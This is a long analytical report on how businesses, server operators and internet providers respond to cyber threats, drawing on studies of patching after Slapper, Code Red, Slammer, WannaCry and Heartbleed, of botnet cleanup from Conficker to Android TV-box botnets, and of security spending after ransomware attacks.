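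Technical tests avoid the problem that firms choose whether to get certified. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 study of 200 flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet, in which the Cyber Essentials controls dealt with 99%. In a 2019 study of 137 flaws affecting 20 small and medium-sized firms, the controls fully dealt with 69% and partly dealt with another 29%. These results show that the controls work against known technical weaknesses when a firm applies them properly. They are less informative about phishing, by far the most common attack on UK businesses, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to trick staff.

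### What "cheap" leaves out

Many basic controls cost little to buy but take people a lot of time. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that users who ignore security advice are behaving rationally, because following it takes everyone some effort every day, while attacks harm only a few people each year. If a piece of advice lowers the share of people harmed each year by Δp, and each victim loses H, it is worth following only if the average user's effort is worth less than Δp × H a year.

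This is a demanding test. Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends ten hours cleaning up. That averages six minutes per user per year, so even advice that prevented every attack would have to take less than a second a day to pass. Herley also put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online, which is about 2.6 minutes of work at the minimum wage. If users spent a minute a day checking web addresses, that time would be worth $15.9 billion a year at twice the minimum wage, more than 260 times the losses.

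A tenfold rise in attacks makes more of the advice worthwhile, but not all of it. The limit in the first example rises to about ten seconds a day, and the limit for phishing to 26 minutes a year. Spending a minute a day on web addresses would still cost over 26 times as much as the losses. Suppose a login code takes ten seconds to enter and prevents all phishing. Entering one every week takes about nine minutes a year, which is worthwhile only at the new rate of attack. Entering one every working day takes about 37 minutes a year, which is too much at either rate. Whether MFA passes Herley's test may therefore depend on how often the system asks for a code.

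Some security advice has no benefit, and a rise in attacks does not change that. Herley found no evidence that a browser warning about a faulty security certificate had ever saved a user from harm, because nearly all such warnings came from legitimate websites. A strong password does not protect against malware that records keystrokes. US banks generally reimbursed fraud victims, so users had little of their own money at stake. New kinds of attack also tend to bring new advice, but users can put only limited effort into following it. One official US list already contained 51 tips, each at least a page long.

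Herley's figures are old and concern private individuals. A company bears more of its own losses than an individual does, but it also pays for its employees' time. In 2016 the median Italian firm spent about €91 per employee on security. That includes the pay of security staff but not the time other employees spent on passwords and warnings. If a typical employee earned €29,700 for 1,700 hours of work, one minute per working day spent on such tasks cost the firm about €64 per employee a year. Counting that minute would raise the firm's security costs by about 70%.

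Disruption and old equipment add to the cost. One large manufacturer told DSIT's interviewers that its machines depend on old software that would not meet the Cyber Essentials standard. A small health and social care business said it could not simply find £18,000 for new computers. A medium-sized wholesaler or retailer bought a customer database that did not support MFA, although an employee had pointed this out beforehand. Firms like these may have to buy new machines or change suppliers to add a missing control, even if the control itself is free.

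In 2016 only a third of Italian firms encrypted any data, although good encryption software was free and could protect business email with almost no effort. Twice as many paid for staff training. Biancotti suspects that sellers of security products had little reason to recommend free software. But large-scale encryption takes staff time, makes some devices awkward to use and can destroy data if someone loses the keys.

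Herley's objection mostly doesn't apply to automatic updates, email filters and overnight backups, because they take almost none of users' time. But somebody still has to set them up and check that they work. One Cyber Essentials user told Pye Tait Consulting that the scheme had drawn its attention to 500 to 600 machines nearing the end of their supported life, which nobody would otherwise have been watching. The smallest firms, which have the most protection left to add, also have the fewest people to do it. The person responsible for security had a specific IT role in only 3% of UK businesses with fewer than ten employees. But more of these firms are paying for outside help. In late 2025, 44% had an external security provider, up from 39% a year earlier.

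## How fast do organizations patch once an attack is spreading?

Only about a third of UK businesses have a policy of installing security updates within 14 days, but organizations may behave differently in an emergency. Worms are a better test of this because the patch usually existed before the worm did, and researchers could scan the internet to see which machines were patched.

### Two waves of patching

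On July 30, 2002, the developers of OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt connections, disclosed a flaw that let attackers take over a web server. They released patches within minutes, and the major open-source operating systems had updates within two days. In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed 891 web servers that used OpenSSL, probing each at least twice a day to see whether its administrator had fixed the flaw.

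Administrators had fixed 16% of the servers after one day, 23% after a week and just under a third after two weeks. Patching had almost stopped by the end of the third week, with about 60% of the servers still vulnerable. On September 13, a server owner reported Slapper, a worm that exploited the flaw and added each infected machine to a botnet. A second wave of patching began. Rescorla, posting as ekr in *Due Diligence?* on Slashdot, reported that a third of the servers were still vulnerable two weeks later. In November, *Security holes aren't being filled* (Lemos, 2002) reported that three in ten were still vulnerable.

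About 40% of the servers got a fix before the worm appeared, and a little over a quarter got one afterward. About a third probably never did. This last group included servers at universities, government agencies and well-known internet providers, so not all of them were abandoned.

The second wave is good evidence that attacks make organizations act. Soon after the worm arrived, administrators fixed almost half of the servers that were still vulnerable after six weeks of warnings. News of the worm spread through the same channels as the original warning, so Rescorla doubts that most of these administrators had missed the warning. More likely, they were waiting until somebody exploited the flaw. Waiting can be sensible, because patches sometimes have bugs. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) describes a tradeoff between instability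 from patching too soon and a break-in from patching too late. But Rescorla did not record which servers Slapper had infected, so the second wave may include servers that were patched only after a break-in.

Waiting to patch works only if attackers are slow. The Slapper worm appeared 45 days after the flaw it exploited became public, when just under 60% of the servers were still vulnerable. If it had appeared after one day, 84% would have been vulnerable.

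Before the worm, however, slow patching mattered less than the number of administrators who did nothing. The curve Rescorla fitted to the first wave implies that an average of 71% of the servers were vulnerable over the first four weeks. The average would still have been 60% if everyone who patched in that time had done so immediately.

Administrators also rarely used the easiest remedy. They could have removed the danger by editing one line of a settings file to turn off an outdated version of the encryption protocol, which hardly any visitors still needed. No more than ten servers in the sample ever appeared to have this fix. More than 90% of the advisories from software suppliers didn't mention that only servers with the old protocol were at risk, so most administrators probably didn't know the option existed. Most administrators who installed the first repaired version of OpenSSL didn't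 install the second, which was released ten days later and fixed a less serious problem. Rescorla concludes that users have "a limited appetite for security fixes".

Hosting companies, which run servers for many customers, greatly affected how many servers were fixed and when. After 27 days, 15% of the 69 sampled servers at Verio, a large hosting company, were still vulnerable, compared with 71% of those on networks with four or fewer sampled servers. Another hosting company, Alabanza, fixed none of its servers in the first wave but all of them after the worm.

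### A worm with a return date

Owners of vulnerable machines had been similarly slow to patch against Code Red a year earlier, even though they knew when the worm would return. It exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that Microsoft had patched on June 26, 2001. On July 19, a new version of the worm infected more than 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours. Its author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the first, so owners had 12 days to prepare.

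In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy probed a random 10,000 of the infected machines every day from July 24. Despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return, the number of patched machines grew by an average of only 1.5% a day through the end of July. The worm resumed on schedule and infected about 275,000 machines on August 1. The share of patched machines rose substantially only after that, from 32% to 64%.

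These owners' own machines were infected, though many owners may not have known it. The number of infected machines rose sharply around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening. Moore and colleagues suspect that many were office computers whose users didn't realize they were running a web server. Restarting a machine removed the worm but didn't fix the flaw. The networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

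By August 14, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the UK and 60% in the US, but only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China. Moore and colleagues call for better communication with countries where people don't speak English. But language can't be the whole explanation, because Germany (56%) did much better than Australia (37%). Pressure from internet providers may have helped in some places. Some providers quickly told customers their machines were spreading the worm, and some temporarily blocked web traffic to and from customers' machines.

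### Too fast for anyone to respond

The Slammer worm, which began spreading on January 25, 2003, spread so fast that patching after it appeared could not have helped. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in its database software six months earlier, in July 2002.

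Code Red had to open a connection to each address it tried and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. After about three minutes, infected machines were trying more than 55 million addresses a second.

Defenders reacted to the Slammer worm quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many networks were blocking the kind of traffic it used, which was easy because few important services needed that traffic. This relieved congestion but did not limit the spread, since the worm had already reached almost every vulnerable machine. Slammer carried no destructive code, yet the traffic it generated led to canceled flights and cash machine failures. If it had erased data as it spread, blocking it an hour later would have saved very little data.

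Code Red had spread 18 months earlier and Slapper four months earlier, but at least 75,000 machines, including some of Microsoft's own, still lacked a six-month-old patch. Many owners had fixed whichever flaw was in the news because of earlier worms, but that did not ensure they would fix the next one in time.

Slammer also made less common software a more attractive target. Moore and colleagues calculate that a worm this fast could infect a population of only 20,000 vulnerable machines in under an hour. Before Slammer, attackers had little reason to write worms for so few machines, because random scanning took too long to find them.

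### Eight weeks of warnings

Direct warnings may not be enough either. In March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that WannaCry, a worm that spread ransomware, exploited that May. NHS Digital, which ran national IT systems for England's health service, sent alerts on March 17 and April 28 asking NHS trusts to install the patch. Trusts are the organizations that run hospitals and other services. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the attack on May 12 still locked devices at 34 of the 236 trusts and at 595 family doctors' practices. The health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments.

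Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. About 5% of the health service's equipment ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported but patched immediately after the attack. Some XP machines were medical scanners that hospitals couldn't update themselves but could have isolated from the rest of the network.

Before the attack, the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the alerts, and NHS Digital could not force them to. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts, and none had passed. It found that the organizations following its advice mostly had fairly mature security already, while the vulnerable ones were not acting. It believed trusts misunderstood the risk and overestimated their readiness, rather than neglecting security. Trusts that thought they were prepared still saw little reason to respond to a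 rise in attacks elsewhere.

An earlier attack did not guarantee better protection either. Two of the infected trusts had been infected before. One of them, Northern Lincolnshire and Goole, had canceled 2,800 appointments after a ransomware attack seven months earlier.

The health service moved much faster once WannaCry was spreading. On the day of the attack, national officials told organizations to confirm by midnight that they had installed the patch or, if infected, had taken remedial steps. IT suppliers worked through the weekend, and by Sunday evening 44% of family doctors' practices had the patch. The National Audit Office does not separate practices that patched that weekend from those that had patched earlier.

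Some trusts without infections took the more drastic step of shutting down email and other systems as a precaution, and their staff went back to pen and paper. 46 trusts reported disruption without reporting an infection. The disruption was partly due to these shutdowns and partly due to the trusts' reliance on data from infected trusts.

Luck probably limited the damage more than the weekend's patching did. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a kill switch in the worm that stopped it from locking any more devices. NHS England thinks infections were concentrated in the north and the Midlands partly because the worm reached those regions before the researcher stopped it.

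### A fast start and a long tail

Organizations responded much faster to Heartbleed, another flaw in OpenSSL, which became public on April 7, 2014. It let anyone read parts of a server's memory, which could contain passwords and the secret keys that protect its traffic. Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate in *The Matter of Heartbleed* that 24–55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites initially had the flaw. Two days after it became public, the share was 11.5%, and by June 4 it was 3.1%. Nearly all of the improvement came in the first two weeks.

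The most popular sites were the fastest. All but five of the top 100 were safe within a day, and all of the top 500 were safe within two days. They acted mainly because of the publicity and the obvious danger, before most had experienced an attack. Durumeric and colleagues found no attempt to exploit the flaw on the networks they monitored until more than 21 hours after it became public. A few large companies, including Google and Cloudflare, had learned of the flaw early and were already protected.

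Patching was slower across the internet as a whole. Kudelski Security (2014) counted 1.76 million vulnerable machines on April 10 and 1.47 million three days later. Constantin (2014) reported, from a count with lower totals, that owners had fixed almost 300,000 servers in the first month but only about 9,000 in the month before late June. Around 300,000 were still vulnerable, and fixing them at that pace would have taken almost three years. In Austria the later decline was steeper. CERT.at, the national computer emergency team, counted 1,850 vulnerable web servers on April 19 and 740 at the end of July (*Heartbleed in Österreich*, 2014). Vulnerable mail servers fell only from 1,000 to 520.

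As in 2002, a few hosting companies had a large effect on the totals. Two days after disclosure, ten networks held more than half of all vulnerable web servers but less than 9% of all encrypted web servers. When several of these networks patched their machines on April 22 and 23, the vulnerable share of encrypted servers worldwide fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a day.

Patching was only the first step, because an attacker might already have copied a server's secret key. Security experts therefore advised owners to create a new key, obtain a new certificate (the file that proves a website's identity) and cancel the old one. Among popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days, 73% installed the patch within the following month, but only 10% replaced their certificates. Of the sites that replaced them, 14% kept the same key, which made the replacement useless, and only 19% canceled the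 old certificate. So at most about 2% of the sites still vulnerable after two days completed the full remedy within the month. Sites that patched in the first two days may have been more careful.

### Telling operators which machines to fix

Three weeks after disclosure, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether a direct warning would restart patching. They identified the operators of about 150,000 vulnerable machines and randomly divided the operators into two groups. They left out devices such as printers and firewalls, which made up more than half of the vulnerable machines they had found, because owners often had no way to patch them. Each operator was sent an email with a list of its vulnerable machines and a link to advice, the first group on April 28 and the second on May 7.

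After one day, 20.6% of the operators in the first group had begun patching, compared with 10.8% in the second. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the email increased the share who had begun patching by almost half. That is a large effect for an email, especially after three weeks of worldwide publicity.

Seventeen operators answered a follow-up survey. All of them already knew about Heartbleed and said their organizations had done something about it. They most often explained the remaining vulnerable machines by saying that somebody else controlled them or that their own scans had missed them. The sample is tiny and consists of people who replied positively to the emails. Still, it suggests that some organizations willing to fix their machines remain exposed because they don't know which ones are vulnerable.

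Durumeric and colleagues counted an operator as having acted if it fixed at least one machine on its list, so the results don't show how many machines became safe. The second group caught up after receiving its own email, and about 57% of operators in both groups eventually acted. Because both groups received emails, the experiment can't show whether the warnings led more operators to act or only led them to act sooner.

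### Response times and ceilings

These studies support rough estimates for each episode. Each ceiling below is a share of the machines or organizations in a group. For Slapper, Code Red and Heartbleed, the group includes only those that were vulnerable at the start.

| Episode and group | Time between patch and attack | Response time | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, machines infected on July 19, 2001 | 23 days | 12 days or less | 48–64% |
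| Slapper, web servers using OpenSSL | 45 days | Less than two weeks | About 70% |
| Slammer, vulnerable database software | Six months | Too slow to matter | Less than 10% escaped infection in the first ten minutes |
| WannaCry, family doctors' practices in England | About eight weeks | About three days | At least 44% |
| Heartbleed, popular encrypted websites | Less than a day | Less than two days | 87–94% |

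After Code Red, owners eventually patched 64% of machines, half of them by July 31, 12 days after the main outbreak. But the final share may have been lower. In the ten countries with the most infections, which had about 81% of infected machines, the average patching rate on August 14, weighted by infections, was only about 48%. The 64% figure may describe a later date or a different set of machines. If the final share was lower, owners would have reached half of it sooner, making the response time shorter.

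The Slapper response time covers only the second wave of patching, since the first came before the attack. The WannaCry estimate assumes that nearly all practices eventually installed the patch. Even if only 24% of popular sites were vulnerable to Heartbleed at first, more than half of the drop to 3.1% had happened after two days, when the share was already below the midpoint of about 13.5%.

The table does not show that organizations as a whole became faster at patching between 2001 and 2014, because the Heartbleed and Code Red rows cover different groups. The Heartbleed row covers popular websites, many of which have professional staff. The Code Red row includes many home users and small businesses, and leaves out everybody who patched before the worm arrived. A fairer comparison is between Heartbleed and a 2008 flaw in the Debian operating system's version of OpenSSL, which produced keys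 that attackers could guess. Durumeric and colleagues found that server operators patched Heartbleed somewhat faster than they had replaced those weak keys, though Heartbleed's greater publicity may explain some of the difference.

In several of these episodes, a large share of those who eventually acted did so within days or a couple of weeks. That is faster than most organizational changes and supports the view that many organizations can do more when they have to. But each estimate describes the response to one well-publicized flaw. An organization that can rush out one patch over a weekend may not be able to do so every week, so its response to a steady stream of new attacks would also depend on how much patching it can routinely handle.

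### What software makers changed

Microsoft responded to the worms more slowly than its customers did, but its changes lasted longer. In January 2002, six months after Code Red, Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features. Microsoft then stopped most Windows development for about two months while its programmers took security training and searched existing code for flaws. Most editions of Windows Server 2003 no longer installed Microsoft's web server unless the administrator chose it, which made people less likely to run a vulnerable web server without knowing it, as they had during Code Red.

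Windows XP came with a firewall that could block unwanted connections from the internet, but users had to turn it on. In August 2004, Microsoft released Service Pack 2, a free update that turned the firewall on by default. The firewall could then stop many worms even on a machine that lacked the latest patch, and the user didn't have to know about the flaw.

Changing the default therefore removed much of the effort that had kept ceilings low, but it came three years after Code Red. It also did nothing for older versions of Windows or for machines that never received the update, and the Conficker worm still infected millions of Windows machines from late 2008. Organizations also had to maintain their own firewalls. The NHS bodies that WannaCry infected in 2017 could have kept it out by managing their internet firewalls properly, even without the patch.

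## Who cleaned up the botnets, and how long did it take?

Administrators who patched their servers after Slapper or Heartbleed were protecting themselves, but the owner of a machine in a botnet has much less reason to act because most of the damage falls on others. Many owners don't know their machines are infected. This makes botnets the hardest case for the claim that organizations will use their slack once attacks rise. Cleanup depends largely on whether somebody else acts for the owners.

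### Six years of Conficker

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows machines in November 2008, left an unusually clear record of its cleanup. It exploited a flaw that Microsoft had just patched, but a third of machines still lacked the patch the following January. Each infected machine looked for instructions at 250 new web addresses a day. A coalition of companies and researchers worked out how the worm generated these addresses and registered or blocked them before the attackers could use them, so the attackers lost control of most of the botnet in early 2009. The infected machines kept contacting the addresses, and the defenders' servers logged every attempt.

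*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) compares 62 countries using the logs from February 2009 to September 2014. The number of infected machines grew until around the end of 2010, then fell by 37% a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. The decline ranged from 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years.

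Much of this slow decline may have come from people replacing old computers rather than cleaning them. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista, the main versions it infected.

Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, ran national cleanup campaigns. Typically, a central body collected data on infections, internet providers notified their customers, and a website or call center helped people remove the malware. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker declined faster in these countries than elsewhere (p = 0.54), but with so few campaigns to compare, they could have missed a modest effect. Staff at Germany's cleanup center also told them that much of the country's response to Conficker came before the center opened in 2010.

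Participants in the German and Dutch campaigns said they had passed data on Conficker infections to providers. The providers may have decided that cleaning up a botnet its creators had abandoned wasn't worth the expense, so Conficker is weaker evidence about botnets that are still doing damage. But the infected machines were open to other attackers. About 15% of the internet addresses in the logs of GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's logs.

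Infections were much more clearly linked to software piracy than to the campaigns. At the peak, countries with high piracy rates had 5.5 times as many infections per XP or Vista user as countries with low rates and similar technological development. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear Microsoft will disable their software. Automatic updates, like the firewall that Microsoft turned on by default, protect people who would never have secured their computers themselves.

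### Most infections were on a few networks

Internet providers can identify the customers behind infected machines, contact them and cut them off. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) measured how many infected machines were on each provider's network. It used a spam trap, a set of email addresses that nobody had published or used, so practically everything arriving there was spam. From 2005 to 2008, about 138 million internet addresses connected to the trap. Botnets sent most spam at the time, so these addresses mostly belonged to infected machines.

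Ten providers accounted for about 30% of the addresses worldwide, and 50 accounted for more than half. The next 150 added only eight percentage points. Although there were somewhere between 4,000 and 100,000 providers, getting a few dozen well-known companies to act would have covered much of the problem.

These companies had many infections partly because they had many customers. But providers of similar size often differed a hundredfold in infections, and at least tenfold within the US and within Germany. Twenty-eight providers were among the 50 with the most infections per customer in all four years. This suggests that providers could largely choose how much to do about infections, and that many chose to do little.

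One provider with more than four million customers contacted roughly 1,000 of them a month about infections. Van Eeten and colleagues estimated that between 40,000 and 200,000 of its customers had infected machines. At that rate, reaching them all would have taken between three and 17 years, even if no more machines became infected.

Some providers tried a cheaper remedy that required no contact with customers. They stopped customers' machines from sending email directly to the rest of the internet. In several cases spam fell but returned to its old level within about a month, because the infected machines started sending it through the provider's mail servers.

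### What happened when a provider quarantined its customers

Mirai is a family of malware that infects cameras, video recorders, routers and other devices, often by trying their default passwords. Owners can't easily tell that a camera is infected, and no antivirus program will clean it for them. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an internet provider could get owners to clean up their devices anyway.

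Researchers worked with a European internet provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. The provider quarantined the first group, whose members could then reach only 41 websites, such as webmail and online banking. Any other page led to a notice about the infection with instructions for removing it. Customers could end the quarantine at once by filling in a form about the steps they had taken, but the provider withdrew this option from anyone it had to quarantine repeatedly. The second group got the same information by email only. The provider neither notified nor quarantined the third group for 14 days.

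The researchers counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if they saw no sign of Mirai for another 21 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Emailed | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Left alone | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

After two weeks, 8% of quarantined customers were still infected, compared with 26% of those left alone. The groups were small, but the difference was statistically significant. The emails had no measurable effect, unlike the warnings about Heartbleed, which went to server operators. Only half of the emailed customers the researchers interviewed remembered getting the message.

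Quarantine gave customers a notice they could hardly miss and a reason to act on it. An infected device causes its owner almost no trouble until the provider cuts off their internet access. About 40% of quarantined customers told the provider they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who were only emailed. Many customers didn't understand the problem. Around a third ran antivirus software on their computers, which does nothing for an infected camera, but 90% of these customers were also clean within two weeks.

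The high cleanup rate among customers who heard nothing may not reflect a response to the threat, because Mirai usually runs only in a device's memory and switching the device off and on removes it. In the laboratory, most vulnerable devices were reinfected within an hour of restarting. But only 5% of the 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the experiment had another infection in the following five months, and Çetin and colleagues could not explain why so few did.

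The provider's business customers, who received no warnings, were slower than households to clean up their infections. Only 58% were clean after 14 days, and the median infection lasted 198 hours, three times as long as in households that also received no warnings. This is probably because businesses keep devices such as security cameras running all the time. The sample is small, but it does not suggest that organizations notice and fix such infections sooner than households do.

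Quarantine also helps only with infections the provider knows about. This provider relied on a daily list from Shadowserver, a nonprofit that tracks infected machines. On a typical day, the list included about a tenth of the infected customers the researchers detected with their own sensors.

### Four months without McColo

Defenders can also target the servers that control infected machines instead of cleaning up the machines themselves. In 2008, servers at McColo, a hosting company in California, controlled six major botnets. Complaints about McColo's customers had achieved little. Then the Washington Post showed the results of its investigation to the two companies that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off on November 11, as Clayton (2009) recounts in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*.

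Spam fell immediately. Google's *2008* (2009), a review of the year in spam, put the drop at 70%, while Spamhaus, an organization that tracks spammers, measured about 60%. But the machines in the botnets were still infected, and they started sending spam again when McColo briefly got back online through another company a few days later.

eWeek's *Spam Levels Creep Back Up 2 Weeks After McColo Shutdown* reported that two of the botnets, Asprox and Rustock, had found new hosts within two weeks. Srizbi, which had once sent half of all spam, appeared to be finished. Total spam volume took four months to return to its old level, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). If volume stayed 70% below that level for two weeks and then rose steadily, two companies' decision to drop McColo as a customer prevented almost 40% of the spam that people would otherwise have received in those months.

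Later shutdowns achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after 3FN, another provider that hosted criminals, went offline in 2009. After a third provider, Real Host, was shut down, spam recovered in two days. The attackers adapted faster than the owners of infected machines cleaned them.

### Botnets of TV boxes

Many of the largest botnets now consist of cheap Android TV boxes. The botnets' operators use them to defraud advertisers and to take websites offline by flooding them with traffic. They also rent out the box owners' internet connections through "residential proxy" services, which make a customer's traffic appear to come from an ordinary home.

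Botnet devices often arrive with the malware already installed. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts that botnet at more than 10 million such devices. In November 2026, Google and its partners disrupted XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million devices. Zorz (2026), in *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it*, reports that the manufacturer had built the backdoor into the firmware, the basic software a device needs to run. Restarting such a device or changing its password won't help, so the owner can do little except unplug it.

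Google, on the other hand, could act against all the boxes at once. It cut ties with the manufacturer, Videostrong, and took legal action to shut down the servers that controlled the botnet. It also fixed the weakness that had let Videostrong load malware onto devices despite Google's security tests. Slashdot's *Cops Bust Botnet of 1.3 Million Android TV Boxes* (2026) names Japan's National Police Agency as a partner in the operation. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) reports that Google expects the botnet's operators and their affiliates to lose access to at least 10 million other devices.

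Proxy companies helped weaken another botnet, Kimwolf, which had very quickly infected millions of TV boxes by exploiting a flaw in the proxy companies' services. After the security startup Synthient published its research on the flaw in January 2026, dozens of the companies patched it, and the owners of the boxes didn't have to do anything. Krebs reports that the patches helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose attacks network operators could handle far more easily.

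Police followed in late March with an operation against Kimwolf and a related botnet, Aisuru. The results so far are mixed. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported in June that flooding attacks in Russia had not eased. Woollacott's *'Attackers are steering their botnets with greater precision and control'* (2026) found that police action had helped reduce the number of attacks but that those remaining had become more intense. In July, the network company Arelion linked Aisuru to more than 500,000 devices and about a third of the attack traffic it had measured (Tarre, 2026, *Arelion says Aisuru drives one third of DDoS traffic*).

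Attackers can also replace lost machines by renting others. In July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of web domains from NetNut, a proxy service with at least two million devices. Google, which took part in the operation, has observed that proxy operators who lose devices start buying capacity from competitors. It concluded that lasting disruption requires acting against several connected networks at once.

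### Who has a reason to act

Google can act for millions of owners, and it has its own reasons to do so, because the botnets defraud advertisers, who are its main customers, and run on its operating system. Internet providers have similar reach but much weaker incentives. About half of the quarantined customers in the Mirai study called the help desk, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. Of the 97 customers quarantined before the experiment, 13% complained about the disruption and 5% threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider bears these costs, while most of the benefit goes to other networks. Çetin and colleagues note that only a fraction of providers have a quarantine system.

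Providers suffer some of the harm from infections. If a provider's customers send too much spam, other networks may refuse all email from that provider, and customers who can't get their messages through will call to complain. But this pressure was too weak to keep many of the same providers from ranking among the worst year after year. Çetin and colleagues suggest that governments may have to make providers partly liable for infections on their networks.

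In Finland, the national computer emergency team, the telecom regulator and the main internet providers have worked together since 2005 to notify customers and clean up infections. Asghari and colleagues credit this long effort for Finland's consistently low infection rates, but they did not test how much it contributed. Insurers may also be able to press businesses to improve their security. Unlike most internet providers, they pay part of the loss when a customer's security fails.

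## What did organizations change when ransomware surged?

Ransomware can shut down a business, and the victim notices at once, whereas an infected camera in a botnet does its owner almost no harm. If most organizations have cheap protection available that they aren't yet using, the ransomware surge should have led them to use it.

### How extortion became cheap

By 2021, ransomware gangs could buy access to hacked networks from criminals known as access brokers, and rent ransomware from its developers in return for a share of the ransom. Coveware by Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) describes Dharma, an early type of ransomware, as a franchise that promised criminals a reliable product. Cryptocurrency let victims send large sums abroad without going through a bank that could block or reverse the payment.

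The price of access to a victim has kept falling, from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026, according to Poddar's *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (2026).

### Victims compared with bystanders

The best evidence on how firms responded comes from Hajizada and colleagues. They found 102 US organizations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020 and matched each with an organization that had not been attacked, in the same narrow industry and with a similar number of employees. They then compared the security products both groups had in 2018, before the attacks, and in 2022.

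| Average per organization | Attacked, 2018 | Attacked, 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 | Not attacked, 2022 | Estimated effect of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security functions covered (of 5) | 1.54 | 2.42 | 1.51 | 1.93 | +0.47 |
| Core product categories covered (of 4) | 1.31 | 1.91 | 1.41 | 1.37 | +0.64 |
| All product categories covered (of 12) | 1.87 | 4.31 | 2.01 | 3.59 | +0.86 |
| Security products | 2.43 | 6.51 | 2.46 | 5.11 | +1.51 (not statistically significant) |

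The last column gives a difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of being attacked. Attacked organizations covered 0.88 more security functions in 2022 than in 2018, but they would probably have added some protection anyway. Organizations that weren't attacked added 0.42, and subtracting that leaves an effect of about 0.47 (calculated before rounding). The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the attacks, which is plausible because they had almost the same protection in 2018.

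The four core categories are firewalls, software that controls who can log in to what, protection for individual computers, and software that collects activity records from across a network to spot intruders. Only the attacked organizations improved in these categories. The others added nothing on average, even though ransomware was hitting organizations of their size in their own industry.

However, the database that Hajizada and colleagues used changed its product categories between 2018 and 2022, and it probably also expanded its coverage. These changes affect both groups alike, so the study is still good evidence that bystanders did less than victims. But it is weak evidence of how much bystanders did, because some of their 0.42 gain may be products the database missed in 2018, and the new categories could hide a real improvement in core protection.

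The database also lists only products, so it misses changes in practice, such as faster patching or testing backups, that make an organization safer without buying anything. Many of the cheapest improvements available to organizations are of this kind, and bystanders may have made some of them. On the other hand, some supposed bystanders may have suffered attacks they never disclosed, in which case the true gap between victims and bystanders is larger.

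Even the victims covered, on average, fewer than half of the five functions and fewer than half of the core categories at least two years after an attack.

The study can't show how fast victims acted. An organization that bought new protection within a week of an attack in early 2019 looks the same in the data as one that waited until late 2022. Hajizada and colleagues also had data for 2020, but they often knew only the year of an attack, so they couldn't tell whether a 2020 record came before or after the attack.

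### How fast victims hire, and how much they spend

Job advertisements are better evidence of how quickly organizations respond. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) used online job postings from 2010 to 2020 to compare about 1,400 US organizations that had announced a data breach with almost 88,000 that had not. After a breach, an organization was two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job in a given month. The effect was strongest three months after the announcement. Filling the job would take longer still, so this response is much slower than the emergency patching after Heartbleed.

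It was also small. Organizations were about equally likely to start looking for lawyers and public relations staff. In the study's 2025 published version, firms often looked for public relations staff first, and the extra hiring of all three kinds cost the average breached firm about $62,000 a year in wages.

Some of the increase may reflect overall growth in hiring. In the six months after a breach, organizations advertised 31% more cybersecurity jobs than in the six months before, but they also advertised 26% more jobs of every kind. The comparison with other organizations accounts for growth in the whole economy, but organizations with breaches may still have been expanding faster. The effect did not appear after breaches of paper records and other physical data, which suggests that it is real.

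Outside pressure seems to improve how firms respond to breaches. Bana and colleagues found that when a breach caused a sharp rise in news coverage and online searches, firms shifted their hiring toward security roles and away from legal and public relations roles. Most breaches attract little attention, so few firms feel this pressure.

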